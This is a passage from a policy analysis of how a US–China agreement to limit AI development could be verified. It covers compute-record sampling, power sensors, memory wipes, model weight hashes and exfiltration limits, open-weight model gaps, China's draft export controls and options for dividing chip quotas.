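Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two pilots that are under way. In one, Amodo, an engineering firm, is testing a combination of recorders and re-runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. In the other, a government-funded team attacks the equipment at a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing and publishes the results, including the failures. That team controls the test plan, so its findings should be more informative than a developer's own demonstration.

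### How much a small sample can show

Re-running every job would take about as much computing as the original work, but a small random sample can be enough to catch false records. If an operator has filed *k* false records and inspectors re-run a random fraction *p* of all its records, they miss each false one with probability 1 − *p* and miss all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

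| Fraction re-run | 10 false records | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 95% |

When inspectors check a small fraction of records, the number of false records that gives them a 95% chance of detecting at least one is about three divided by that fraction. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents produces a billion equally large records a day, and inspectors re-run one in a million. Re-running those 1,000 records would take one H100 about two and a half hours a day. The inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching the operator by the time it had filed 3 million false records, however long that took.

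Three million records would be 0.3% of one day's work, or about 10^22 FLOP at 40% of the chips' rated speed. The MIRI draft would let anyone train with that much compute without asking permission. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would need a hundred times as many false records, and the chance of hiding all of them would be negligible.

The arithmetic assumes that a re-run always distinguishes a true record from a false one. But re-running a true record can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers differently depending on how the software groups users' requests. Cankaya thinks operators can solve this by logging a few details, such as the size of each group, and has reproduced the calculations of one small open model exactly. Doing the same for every model and every software update would be much more work. If 1% of true records failed to match, the 1,000 daily checks in the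 example would produce ten false alarms.

A failed match doesn't show whether someone cheated or a component broke, so governments would need to agree in advance how to respond. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, and then a temporary pause of the data centre. Without agreed steps, a government could dismiss real violations as faults, or accuse its rival of cheating when a cable has failed.

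### Looking for work that nobody recorded

Records can be true but incomplete, as lists of chips can. One remedy is to add up the computing the declared jobs should have needed and compare the total with what the chips could have done. If the declared jobs account for 95% of the capacity, at most 5% is left for anything else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls this probably practical but not yet robustly demonstrated. In a later edit, its author expected prototypes within months.

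Power sensors could also reveal undeclared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23 hours of current. The detection software needed only examples of permitted work, and it raised an alarm when the current didn't match their pattern. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

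This is a strong result for one chip, but the test used a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading one. At the same rate of false alarms, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating, and nobody has shown how well that works. The sensor also has to learn from a sample of permitted work that is complete and has not been tampered with. Kimpson found that an incomplete sample usually caused constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but that a corrupted one could make the sensor miss training with no sign that anything was wrong.

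Inspectors can also periodically verify that a machine's memory has been emptied, which would delete any partly trained model. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the method. The inspectors send a random starting number, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. They ask for the numbers at random locations and allow about a thousandth of a second for each answer. Recalculating a number would take longer, so fast, correct answers show that the numbers are stored and have left almost no room for anything else. The operator then reloads an approved model. The inspectors see only the numbers they asked for, so the operator reveals nothing about its work.

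Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and filled more than 1,900 of its roughly 2,000 megabytes of memory. It then measured how fast a server with H200s could calculate the numbers. From this it estimated that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes if the disks were left out, but more than 24 hours if they were included. The test disk was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4% of a machine's working time without disks and at least 14% with them. A daily wipe would take up 3% without disks and would be impossible with them. Writing to several disks at once or keeping the disks outside the trays might help.

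Amodo Design corrected its first published times because they left out part of the security requirement. The operating system also always keeps a small amount of memory in use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a reliable wipe must cover more than 99.99% of a rack's memory, and its table rates the method as possibly impractical.

### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

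Much of this equipment would be unnecessary if chips recorded how they were used. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip, and inspectors would check the signatures. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties feed encrypted data into an agreed program and receive only the result. An inspector could then test a company's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

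Leading chips already have versions of both features, but these aren't secure enough for a treaty. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

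Even with better engineering, China would have to trust that Nvidia hadn't built a hidden function for the US government into the chips, most of which are American designs. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He recommends that the field give up on a mutually trusted AI chip and let each side check the other with its own devices.

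Cryptography might eventually make it possible to check how chips are used without a sealed room. In a zero-knowledge proof, the operator proves mathematically that a given model produced a given output, without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a test in which one A100, the H100's predecessor, needed 803 seconds to prove a single calculation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. By a rough estimate, that is 2,000 times as long as the calculation itself takes.

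That would be impractical if the operator had to prove everything, but ten A100s could prove about 1,000 samples a day for a model of that size. Rounding is a bigger problem, because these proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips round fractions at every step, so the proven result can differ slightly from the real one. Most versions also require the operator to publish the model's basic design. If researchers solve these problems, the proofs could replace the most delicate part of Cankaya's system without any change to the chips.

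### Older chips and the pace of retrofitting

Fitting these devices to existing chips would be a huge job. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate monitoring might require a sensor or recorder for every chip, or millions of devices in total. Using one per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

Different types of chips add to the work, because a solution for an H100 is only a partial solution for a Google TPU or a Huawei chip. Each type of server may need different connectors, a separate record of its normal power use, and software that reproduces how it rounds numbers. Older chips may also lack security features that some checks rely on, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open whether external devices can fill every such gap.

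Growth makes this worse if new racks arrive without monitoring. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents in 200,000 racks, and crews can fit monitoring to 10,000 racks a month. They would finish in 20 months if no racks were added. But at the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, about 16,000 racks would be added in the first month, and the crews would fall further behind every month.

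A freeze on all new chips would let them catch up, and so would a rule that every new rack must leave the factory with the devices installed, once the devices exist. If production then continued at the present growth rate, the old racks would make up 38% of the stock after a year and 15% after two. But all 200,000 old racks would still need monitoring, because they would be enough for many forbidden training runs.

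Governments could also freeze only new chip designs and let factories keep making existing ones. Engineers would have a fixed list of designs to work on. But the total number of chips would keep growing, and the rule would block chips with better security and the inference-only chips that the hardwired pause depends on. China would probably reject the rule, because its chip makers are behind and would have to keep producing their weaker designs.

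A narrower rule would allow a new chip model only after inspectors had tested the monitoring equipment for it. Chip makers would then have a commercial reason to help develop that equipment, and the variety of unmonitored chips would stop growing. The rule could start as soon as the first monitoring equipment worked, while crews were still fitting it to older racks.

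## Dealing with model weights that already exist

Monitoring equipment can show what a data centre's chips are doing, but not who else has a copy of the models they run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and anyone who can read the file can copy it in minutes without changing the original. A freeze on weights therefore works very differently from a freeze on chips, and its effect depends heavily on what the parties agree to stop.

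| Rule | What inspectors could confirm | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No new models | No large training runs at declared sites | Small runs, and runs on hidden chips |
| No changes to existing models | Declared sites run only the listed versions | Further training elsewhere |
| No release or transfer | Nobody has openly published the weights | Private copies and theft |
| Sealed storage | The sealed copy is intact and nobody is using it | Every other copy |

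A ban on new models in effect restricts computing, and inspectors would enforce it by monitoring large clusters. A ban on modifying existing models is harder to verify because improving a finished model takes much less compute. The MIRI draft treaty would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Breaches of a ban on publishing weights would be impossible to undo but easy to notice, since the publisher wants people to download the weights. Private transfers may leave no sign. If only a small group has received the weights, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

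Under sealed storage, a company would put its weights on drives in a vault, and both governments would add their own seals and cameras. The model would remain usable, like the fuel rods that North Korea kept in monitored storage. That is a weakness if the deal collapses, but it also gives the owner less reason to hide a copy. Requiring deletion would give the owner more reason to hide one, because replacing a leading model can cost more than $100 million.

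### Why nobody can prove deletion

Inspectors can watch a company delete the main copy of a dangerous model, but the company will have made many others in the ordinary course of its work. Barnett explains that developers train a leading model as many parallel copies on different machines. They also save checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) during training. A company that saved one every six hours during a 100-day run would produce 400 of them, and the last few would be almost as good as the finished model. More copies go to the data centres that serve customers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says some weights also end up on researchers' own computers and laptops, but expects companies to phase this out.

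Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium that went into a plant with what came out. Copying model weights uses up no material, so this kind of accounting can't reveal a secret copy. Inspectors who seal a chip in a room know that nobody is using it elsewhere, but if they seal a set of weights, someone may still be using a copy.

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Even if a developer keeps tamper-proof logs throughout training, Barnett concludes, someone might still recover the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the hardware. The developer would find this much easier than an outside thief would. Monitoring that begins after training also can't rule out copies made before it started.

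Negotiators should therefore not count deletion towards breakout time. It is safest to assume that every party still has every model it has ever trained. A country that had given up its chips and the factories that make them might need a decade to recover. A country that still had its chips would need months to train a new model if it had really deleted its best one, but would only have to load the file if it had kept a secret copy.

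### What fingerprints can settle

A hash of a model's weights identifies that version of the model without revealing the weights. Cankaya suggests that an agreement between the United States and China require developers to register a hash of every checkpoint, and of the data used to train it, with at least one independent body. Under the agreement, companies could run only models on an approved list, even for internal work. A model might have to pass a standard set of tests to get on the list.

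Registering hashes of model weights would solve part of the baseline problem. Nobody can calculate the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer that registered its hashes on the day a freeze began could later prove which models it already had. Any unregistered model would count as new. This would prevent developers from backdating models, though they could still rush to finish them before the freeze.

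A hash identifies an exact file, so changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. A list of approved models still works, because inspectors can reject anything that doesn't match it, but a list of banned models is nearly useless, because a banned model no longer matches the list after the smallest change. Both kinds of list apply only to computers that inspectors can check.

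Even on those computers, inspectors need evidence that the chips are running the registered file. They could record traffic and re-run samples, as in the systems described earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another method, in which each chip occasionally saves a hash of the part of the model in its memory, ideally signed by the chip. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training run the developer reported and check that the results match the saved hashes. In 2025, the paper estimated that this logging was one to five years away.

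### Keeping weights inside a building

Even if inspectors can't prove that no copy of the weights has left a building, they can make it hard for another to leave by limiting the building's outgoing bandwidth. A terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and roughly 250 years at one kilobit per second.

| Outbound limit | 70 GB model | 1 TB model | 1.56 TB model |
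|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 56 seconds | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.6 hours | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 6.5 days | 3 months | 5 months |
| 1 kilobit per second | 18 years | 250 years | 400 years |

Compression would shorten these times, but a thief who compressed the terabyte to a tenth of its size would still need 25 years at the lowest speed. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that a guarded data centre could limit hidden signals to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cost of its computers. The estimate is based on three weeks of research rather than a working installation.

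Such a low limit would suit a vault, which has no reason to send anything out. A data centre that serves customers has to send much more. A typical rack might handle 20 kilobytes of text per second, so a site with 1,000 racks could send out a terabyte in 14 hours if it replaced all its answers with pieces of a model. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the answers are genuine. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) finds that such checks can limit leaks but can't prevent them entirely, because a server that answers questions has to send something. The checks could make stealing a whole model very slow, though small secrets might still get out.

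The recorders that Cankaya and colleagues propose would cover only a site's official cables. Someone else would have to make sure that the site had no hidden transmitters and that nobody carried out a terabyte of data on a pocket-sized drive.

Companies need much of the same protection against ordinary spies. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined a scale of security levels for model weights. The lowest, SL1, stops amateurs, while the highest, SL5, could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) translates SL5 into 43 specific controls. A company would keep its weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on bandwidth would keep the weights from leaving even if the other defences failed, and any larger transfer between enclaves would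 have to go on encrypted drives.

The standard is meant to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, since the buildings, hardware and staff take years to prepare. Until then, companies will keep their models on less secure systems, where a foreign intelligence service may already have copied some of them. The standard also assumes that the owner wants to keep the weights inside the enclave. Under a treaty, the owner might smuggle them out, so the other side would need its own people and devices there.

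Proofs of erasure could show that a particular machine no longer holds a model, for example before the machine leaves a monitored site. The memory wipes that Amodo Design tested have to fill all of a system's memory at once, because otherwise the operator could move the file from disk to disk ahead of the wipe. A full rack of Nvidia's GB200 system has about 500 terabytes to fill, enough for hundreds of copies of a leading model. Amodo Design expects to reduce the part that can't be wiped to less than about one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of such a model. But network switches also have memory, and a successful wipe doesn't rule out a copy on a drive that someone removed the day before.

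### From controlling training to controlling inference

If governments can't recall a dangerous model, they have to control the chips that could run it, which means checking far more places than they would to control training. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could form at most about 300 clusters big enough to train a model like Grok 4 in three months.

Running a finished model takes much less compute than training one. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a 1.56-terabyte file and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Those eight chips equal roughly 20 H100s, so the same 20 million H100-equivalents could form about a million clusters that size. A commercial service would use bigger clusters. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists 64 or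 more chips in its setup for Kimi K3.

Existing weights also make hidden chips more useful. If inspectors missed 300,000 H100-equivalents, the owners would have to link them together for a large training run, but they could run 15,000 separate copies of Kimi K3 while the chips stayed scattered.

Each dangerous model trained before a deal moves the problem from a few hundred large sites to a vast number of small ones. Barnett sees two ways to control inference. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research, or they could ensure that chips run only approved models. Either approach would have to cover every cluster big enough to run the dangerous model. Most technical work on verification focuses on large projects instead. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their six layers of checks to projects that use thousands of chips for months,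 partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones.

How much this matters depends on what makes the model dangerous. One copy might be enough to guide someone through making a biological weapon. Automating AI research would probably take thousands of copies working together. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a lot of computing power, people may be able to run it that way only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. So controls on chips would still restrict automated research, but they would do little to stop one person running a model on one server.

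### Open weights and the frontier

Vaults and enclaves can protect only models whose weights companies keep private, and open-weight models aren't far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open flagship models trailed by two to six months at release, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71.

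Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla estimated in September that open models took about 4.4 months to match closed ones in the length of tasks they could complete. Barry puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

These figures probably understate how far open models trail the true frontier, because AI companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. The figures also describe the best open models, which run on large clusters. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model on a widely used index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below.

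Negotiations are likely to take years, much longer than even the longest of these gaps. If developers keep publishing weights at the present pace during two years of talks, anyone will be able to download models better than today's best commercial ones before the parties sign.

Plan A treats existing open models as impossible to recall. According to Astral Codex Ten, it would stop large companies from training new open models after 2030 but wouldn't search anyone's computer for old ones. Companies would instead have to publish their research methods, so that a few of them couldn't control the technology. Astral Codex Ten suspects that governments would adopt the ban and forget the publication requirement. It also doubts that anyone will still be giving away leading models in 2030, when training one might cost $10 billion.

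Developers can't add safeguards to weights after releasing them. Earlier in 2026, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared its use in hacking and terrorism. It lifted the ban once Anthropic promised extra protections. Astral Codex Ten expected open models to catch up with Fable in six to twelve months. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a newer version, Fable 5.1, by early November, only about four months after Plan A came out. But the index measures general ability, and open models are further behind in hacking, one of the government's concerns.

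### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a freeze on publishing weights would depend heavily on Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights, important checkpoints and source code of a large model that met any one of three tests:

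- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

For now, the number of weights matters more than the amount of training compute. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule more narrowly, as applying to models trained on data that Beijing considers important to national security or the economy.

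China's draft export controls are much weaker than a freeze. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) points out that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Anything developers have already published is exempt, which is realistic because no licence could bring it back. Exports for open-source development would get automatic licences and could go ahead once the exporter had registered them, a ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. New open models could therefore probably keep appearing, unless the final rules are stricter.

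The exemption also gives companies a reason to publish quickly, much as an announced cap on chips would encourage stockpiling. ChinaTalk expects some companies to rush out large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation, though the timing could easily be a coincidence.

Even so, the draft could be useful groundwork for a freeze. It treats weights and checkpoints as things a government can define and license, and it required exporters to start registering transfers immediately. China would learn which companies send which models abroad, which it would need to know before it could promise to stop the transfers. But other governments would have no right to see China's registers.

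### Whether existing models are worth worrying about

Barnett doesn't think today's models are catastrophically dangerous, and his plan would let people keep running them. If he is right, negotiators can ignore old weights and focus on preventing more dangerous ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also favours controlling hardware. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, and argues that closing off open models would by itself push the risks into places where governments see less.

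The judgement that current models are safe enough may not last long. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. A model that is a good research assistant could therefore count as dangerous well before it could cause a catastrophe by itself. Its owner would also have strong commercial reasons to overlook the danger.

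Old weights lose value while progress continues. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released it and 93 days behind a month later. Companies replace old models, and people defending computer networks can use newer ones to fix weaknesses that an old one might find. A freeze on training would end this decline, so any weights that leaked beforehand would stay close to the frontier while the freeze lasted. Some dangers don't depend on the frontier, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen keeps that ability after better models appear.

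New models would be easier to contain than existing ones if developers trained them inside secure enclaves and registered every checkpoint. This gives governments a reason to halt large training runs until such enclaves exist, even if they can do nothing about the weights already in circulation.

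## Dividing capacity between countries under a cap

Governments can't divide model weights between countries, because anyone with a copy can make another, so they would have to negotiate over chips instead. Any cap needs a rule for how many chips each country may hold. Chips bought during the talks affect the outcome, because they change each country's share and how much its government would have to give up by signing.

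### Who holds what

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to almost a quarter, depending on what they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of compute it could find and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 900,000 came from Chinese chip makers, 460,000 from legal imports and 450,000 from smuggling. Chinese companies rent the remaining million in data centres abroad, mainly in South-East Asia. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models seem to need, came to nearly the same total.

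| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips owned, without smuggled ones (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Over 70%, five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Chips delivered, from customs records (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad (ChinaTalk) | About the end of 2025 | Not estimated | 14% (range 9–24%) |

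The 15% figure comes from a database that covered only a small part of the world's clusters, so the fall to 10% isn't good evidence of a trend.

China's official figures are in a similar range. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the organisers of a 2025 Chinese industry conference put the country's AI capacity that June at 788 exaflops (788 × 10^18 operations a second) at 16-bit precision, equal to roughly 0.8 million H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If the speech uses the same precision, that is about 1.6 million H100s, a little below ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

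The million rented chips would be the hardest to assign to a country under a treaty. Oracle, an American company, has a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that serves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The cluster would use up part of the American quota if the treaty counts chips by owner, Malaysia's if it counts by location, and China's if it counts by user. Each government will favour the definition that counts the chips against another country's quota.

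### A widening gap

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Fast memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei had to rely on memory made in China, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

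Tao cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's capacity will grow from 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028. That is a 2.7-fold increase in about three years, while the world's stock is growing by almost that factor every year. IDC's projection may be too low, because the figure in the Chinese speech is already about 50% higher than IDC's estimate for 2025.

The United States could narrow the gap quickly by selling chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those sales would raise China's total from 2 million H100-equivalents to 5 million.

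The trend might also reverse later. A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of a Huawei paper, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then China might be able to build its own extreme ultraviolet machines and American data centres might be short of electricity.

### Four rules on the same numbers

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, with 14 million held by the United States, 2 million by China and 4 million by everyone else, which are roughly the figures for the end of 2025. If negotiators need two years and stocks outside China keep growing 2.6-fold a year, the United States will have 95 million and everyone else 27 million. China might add 1.5 million a year from its own factories and from smuggling, which would bring it to 5 million.

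The cap in this example equals whatever exists on the day of signing. The parties could divide it in four ways:

- **Existing holdings.** Everyone keeps what they have.
- **A fixed ratio.** Negotiators settle the shares in advance, as the naval powers did with 5:5:3. The example uses 5:2:3 for the United States, China and the rest.
- **Equal ceilings.** The United States, China and the rest of the world, treated as one party, get the same limit.
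- **Economic size or population.** The United States has about 26% of the world's economic output at market exchange rates and 4% of its people. China has about 17% of each.

| Rule | Limits now (US / China / others), millions | Limits after two years | American surplus, now / later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holdings | 14 / 2 / 4 | 95 / 5 / 27 | None |
| Ratio of 5:2:3 | 10 / 4 / 6 | 64 / 25 / 38 | 4 / 31 |
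| Equal ceilings | 6.7 / 6.7 / 6.7 | 42 / 42 / 42 | 7.3 / 53 |
| Economic size | 5.2 / 3.4 / 11.4 | 33 / 22 / 72 | 8.8 / 62 |
| Population | 0.8 / 3.4 / 15.8 | 5 / 22 / 100 | 13.2 / 90 |

If each country keeps the chips it already has, China does better from an early freeze. The United States would have seven times as many chips as China if the freeze started now, and 19 times as many if it started in two years. China would own more chips under the later freeze, which matters if it mainly wants to run hospitals, factories and armed forces with AI. But if it fears losing a race, the ratio is more important, and the ratio gets worse for China every month. The United States benefits from delay for the same reason, as long as the trend lasts.

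Under the other rules, each country's percentage is the same on either date, so nobody gains a larger share by waiting, and much of the incentive to stockpile before the count disappears. But the United States would have to give up more compute if the deal came later. With a 5:2:3 ratio, it would give up 4 million H100-equivalents now or 31 million in two years, which is more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. The share of American holdings given up would rise only from 29% to 33%, but owners who have just paid for 31 million H100-equivalents will lobby harder than owners of 4 million. So if China hopes for a generous ratio, it should also want an early deal, before the American surplus grows too large for the United States to agree to give it up.

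A large quota may be of little use to a country that can't fill it. Under the early 5:2:3 deal, China could add 2 million H100-equivalents, which would take Huawei a bit over two years to make at its 2026 rate. Under the late deal, China could add 20 million, which would take 23 years at that rate. China would need the right to buy chips as well as own them, and the United States could supply some of them from its surplus.

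The rest of the world gains most from the population rule, which would give it 79% of the total. This rule is also the least likely to be adopted, because the United States would have to give up about 94% of its chips. Negotiators could soften it by letting countries lease unused quota to each other, as companies trade emission permits. The United States would then keep its chips and pay rent for the extra quota. This would give poorer countries an income but would not protect China from American computing power.

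### Would China refuse?

Friedman's objection to Plan A, that a deal preserving a decisive American lead would look like containment, is strongest against a freeze at existing holdings. Scher and colleagues think a halt to superintelligence might have to last decades. Few governments would accept being limited to a tenth of the world's computing power for that long. President Xi told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that he wanted an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for cooperation", according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. He was talking about trade and investment, but a seven-to-one quota would be hard to present as fair or non-discriminatory.

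China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and trails in AI models by perhaps eight months. It argues that a rising, confident country is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to escape a danger it may not believe in.

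A Plan A co-author, replying for the AI Futures Project, argued that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the side in front. The chip figures support this, since China's share in the example falls from 10% to 4% without a freeze. A freeze that actually stopped American growth would therefore benefit China a lot. The co-author concedes that China's reason to sign mostly disappears if it catches up, or if it doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to sign. By this logic, one of the two is always reluctant, and a deal is most likely while both governments think they could lose.

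China's recent behaviour suggests that it cares more about building its chip industry than about how many chips it has now. The US had licensed some sales of H200s, but in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, amid Chinese restrictions on imports, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). A country desperate for computing power would have let them in. If China is willing to be short of chips now in order to make its own later, a freeze would hurt it most by halting production, and a larger share of existing chips might not make up for that.

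Other people expect a growing lead to give Washington more to trade. Under the trade truce of 2025, for example, the Trump administration agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of Chinese critical minerals. The Business Times reports that American officials have since complained about slow deliveries of rare earths. After Washington restricted China's remote access to chips in November, Beijing threatened countermeasures. China also had a near-monopoly of its own to bargain with, and although Washington used its lead to get minerals, nobody has yet used chips to get a limit on AI.

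Trump's remarks after the Shenzhen summit sound more like a sales policy than a quota. On 20 November he said that the United States wanted to sell China only older chips and didn't mind if it sold none, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026). He added that China would make its own chips if it couldn't buy them, and that the two countries were discussing "a very comprehensive deal", but gave no details. A day earlier he said that Nvidia's current generation of chips, Blackwell, could go to China in two or three years, once something better had replaced them. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that a bill in Congress would block such sales for at least 18 months.

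This amounts to a fifth rule, under which China may have the chips that the United States has replaced with newer ones. The rule depends on new chip designs, so if a freeze stopped them, Blackwell would never count as old. But the policy shows that Trump doesn't object to China having more chips in absolute terms. An American negotiator could therefore offer older chips to fill a Chinese quota, if Beijing allowed the imports.

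### Countries outside the two

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the European Union's share of AI compute at 5%. It argues that mid-sized countries must either depend on foreign AI, which exposes them to coercion, or fall behind, and it recommends that they pool their chips, data and researchers. At the end of 2025, 5% of the world's AI compute was about a million H100-equivalents, less than Anthropic was using. A freeze at existing holdings would cap a European pool at that amount.

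Some middle powers could spoil a deal that offered them nothing, because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Plan A would therefore give middle powers a share of compute as a condition of joining. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan forecasts that in 2035 about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, so most middle powers would still have no company of that size.

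Their political influence could be even smaller. In Plan A's scenario, countries ban a training method when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critique predicts that China would object to any voting system in which democracies could outvote it. Without a firm rule, the two big powers could also agree on a share for everyone else and later cut it.

Forethought suggests that middle powers demand access to the United States' best models in exchange for continuing to supply it with chips. To enforce the deal, they would hold kill switches for American data centres, which they could use if Washington withdrew access. No American government would accept this arrangement today, and Forethought presents it as a demand for a much later stage, when governments have understood what is at stake.

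On 20 November Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, saying that otherwise "China will take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). If he carries out the threat, more of the world's new capacity will be built in the United States, and other countries will have less in any later count by location.

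The United States tried national quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Each country in the middle group could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. India had the same basic allowance as Luxembourg. Poland and Portugal were in the middle group, although they share a single market with France and Germany, which were in the top one.

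The Trump administration announced in early 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. It didn't formally withdraw the rule until 16 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The replacement has no quotas, but companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because they might pass the chips on to China. The Diffusion Rule shows that the country that controls supply can set national quotas without anyone else's consent. Other countries have little reason to rely on such quotas, though, since the next president dropped them within months.

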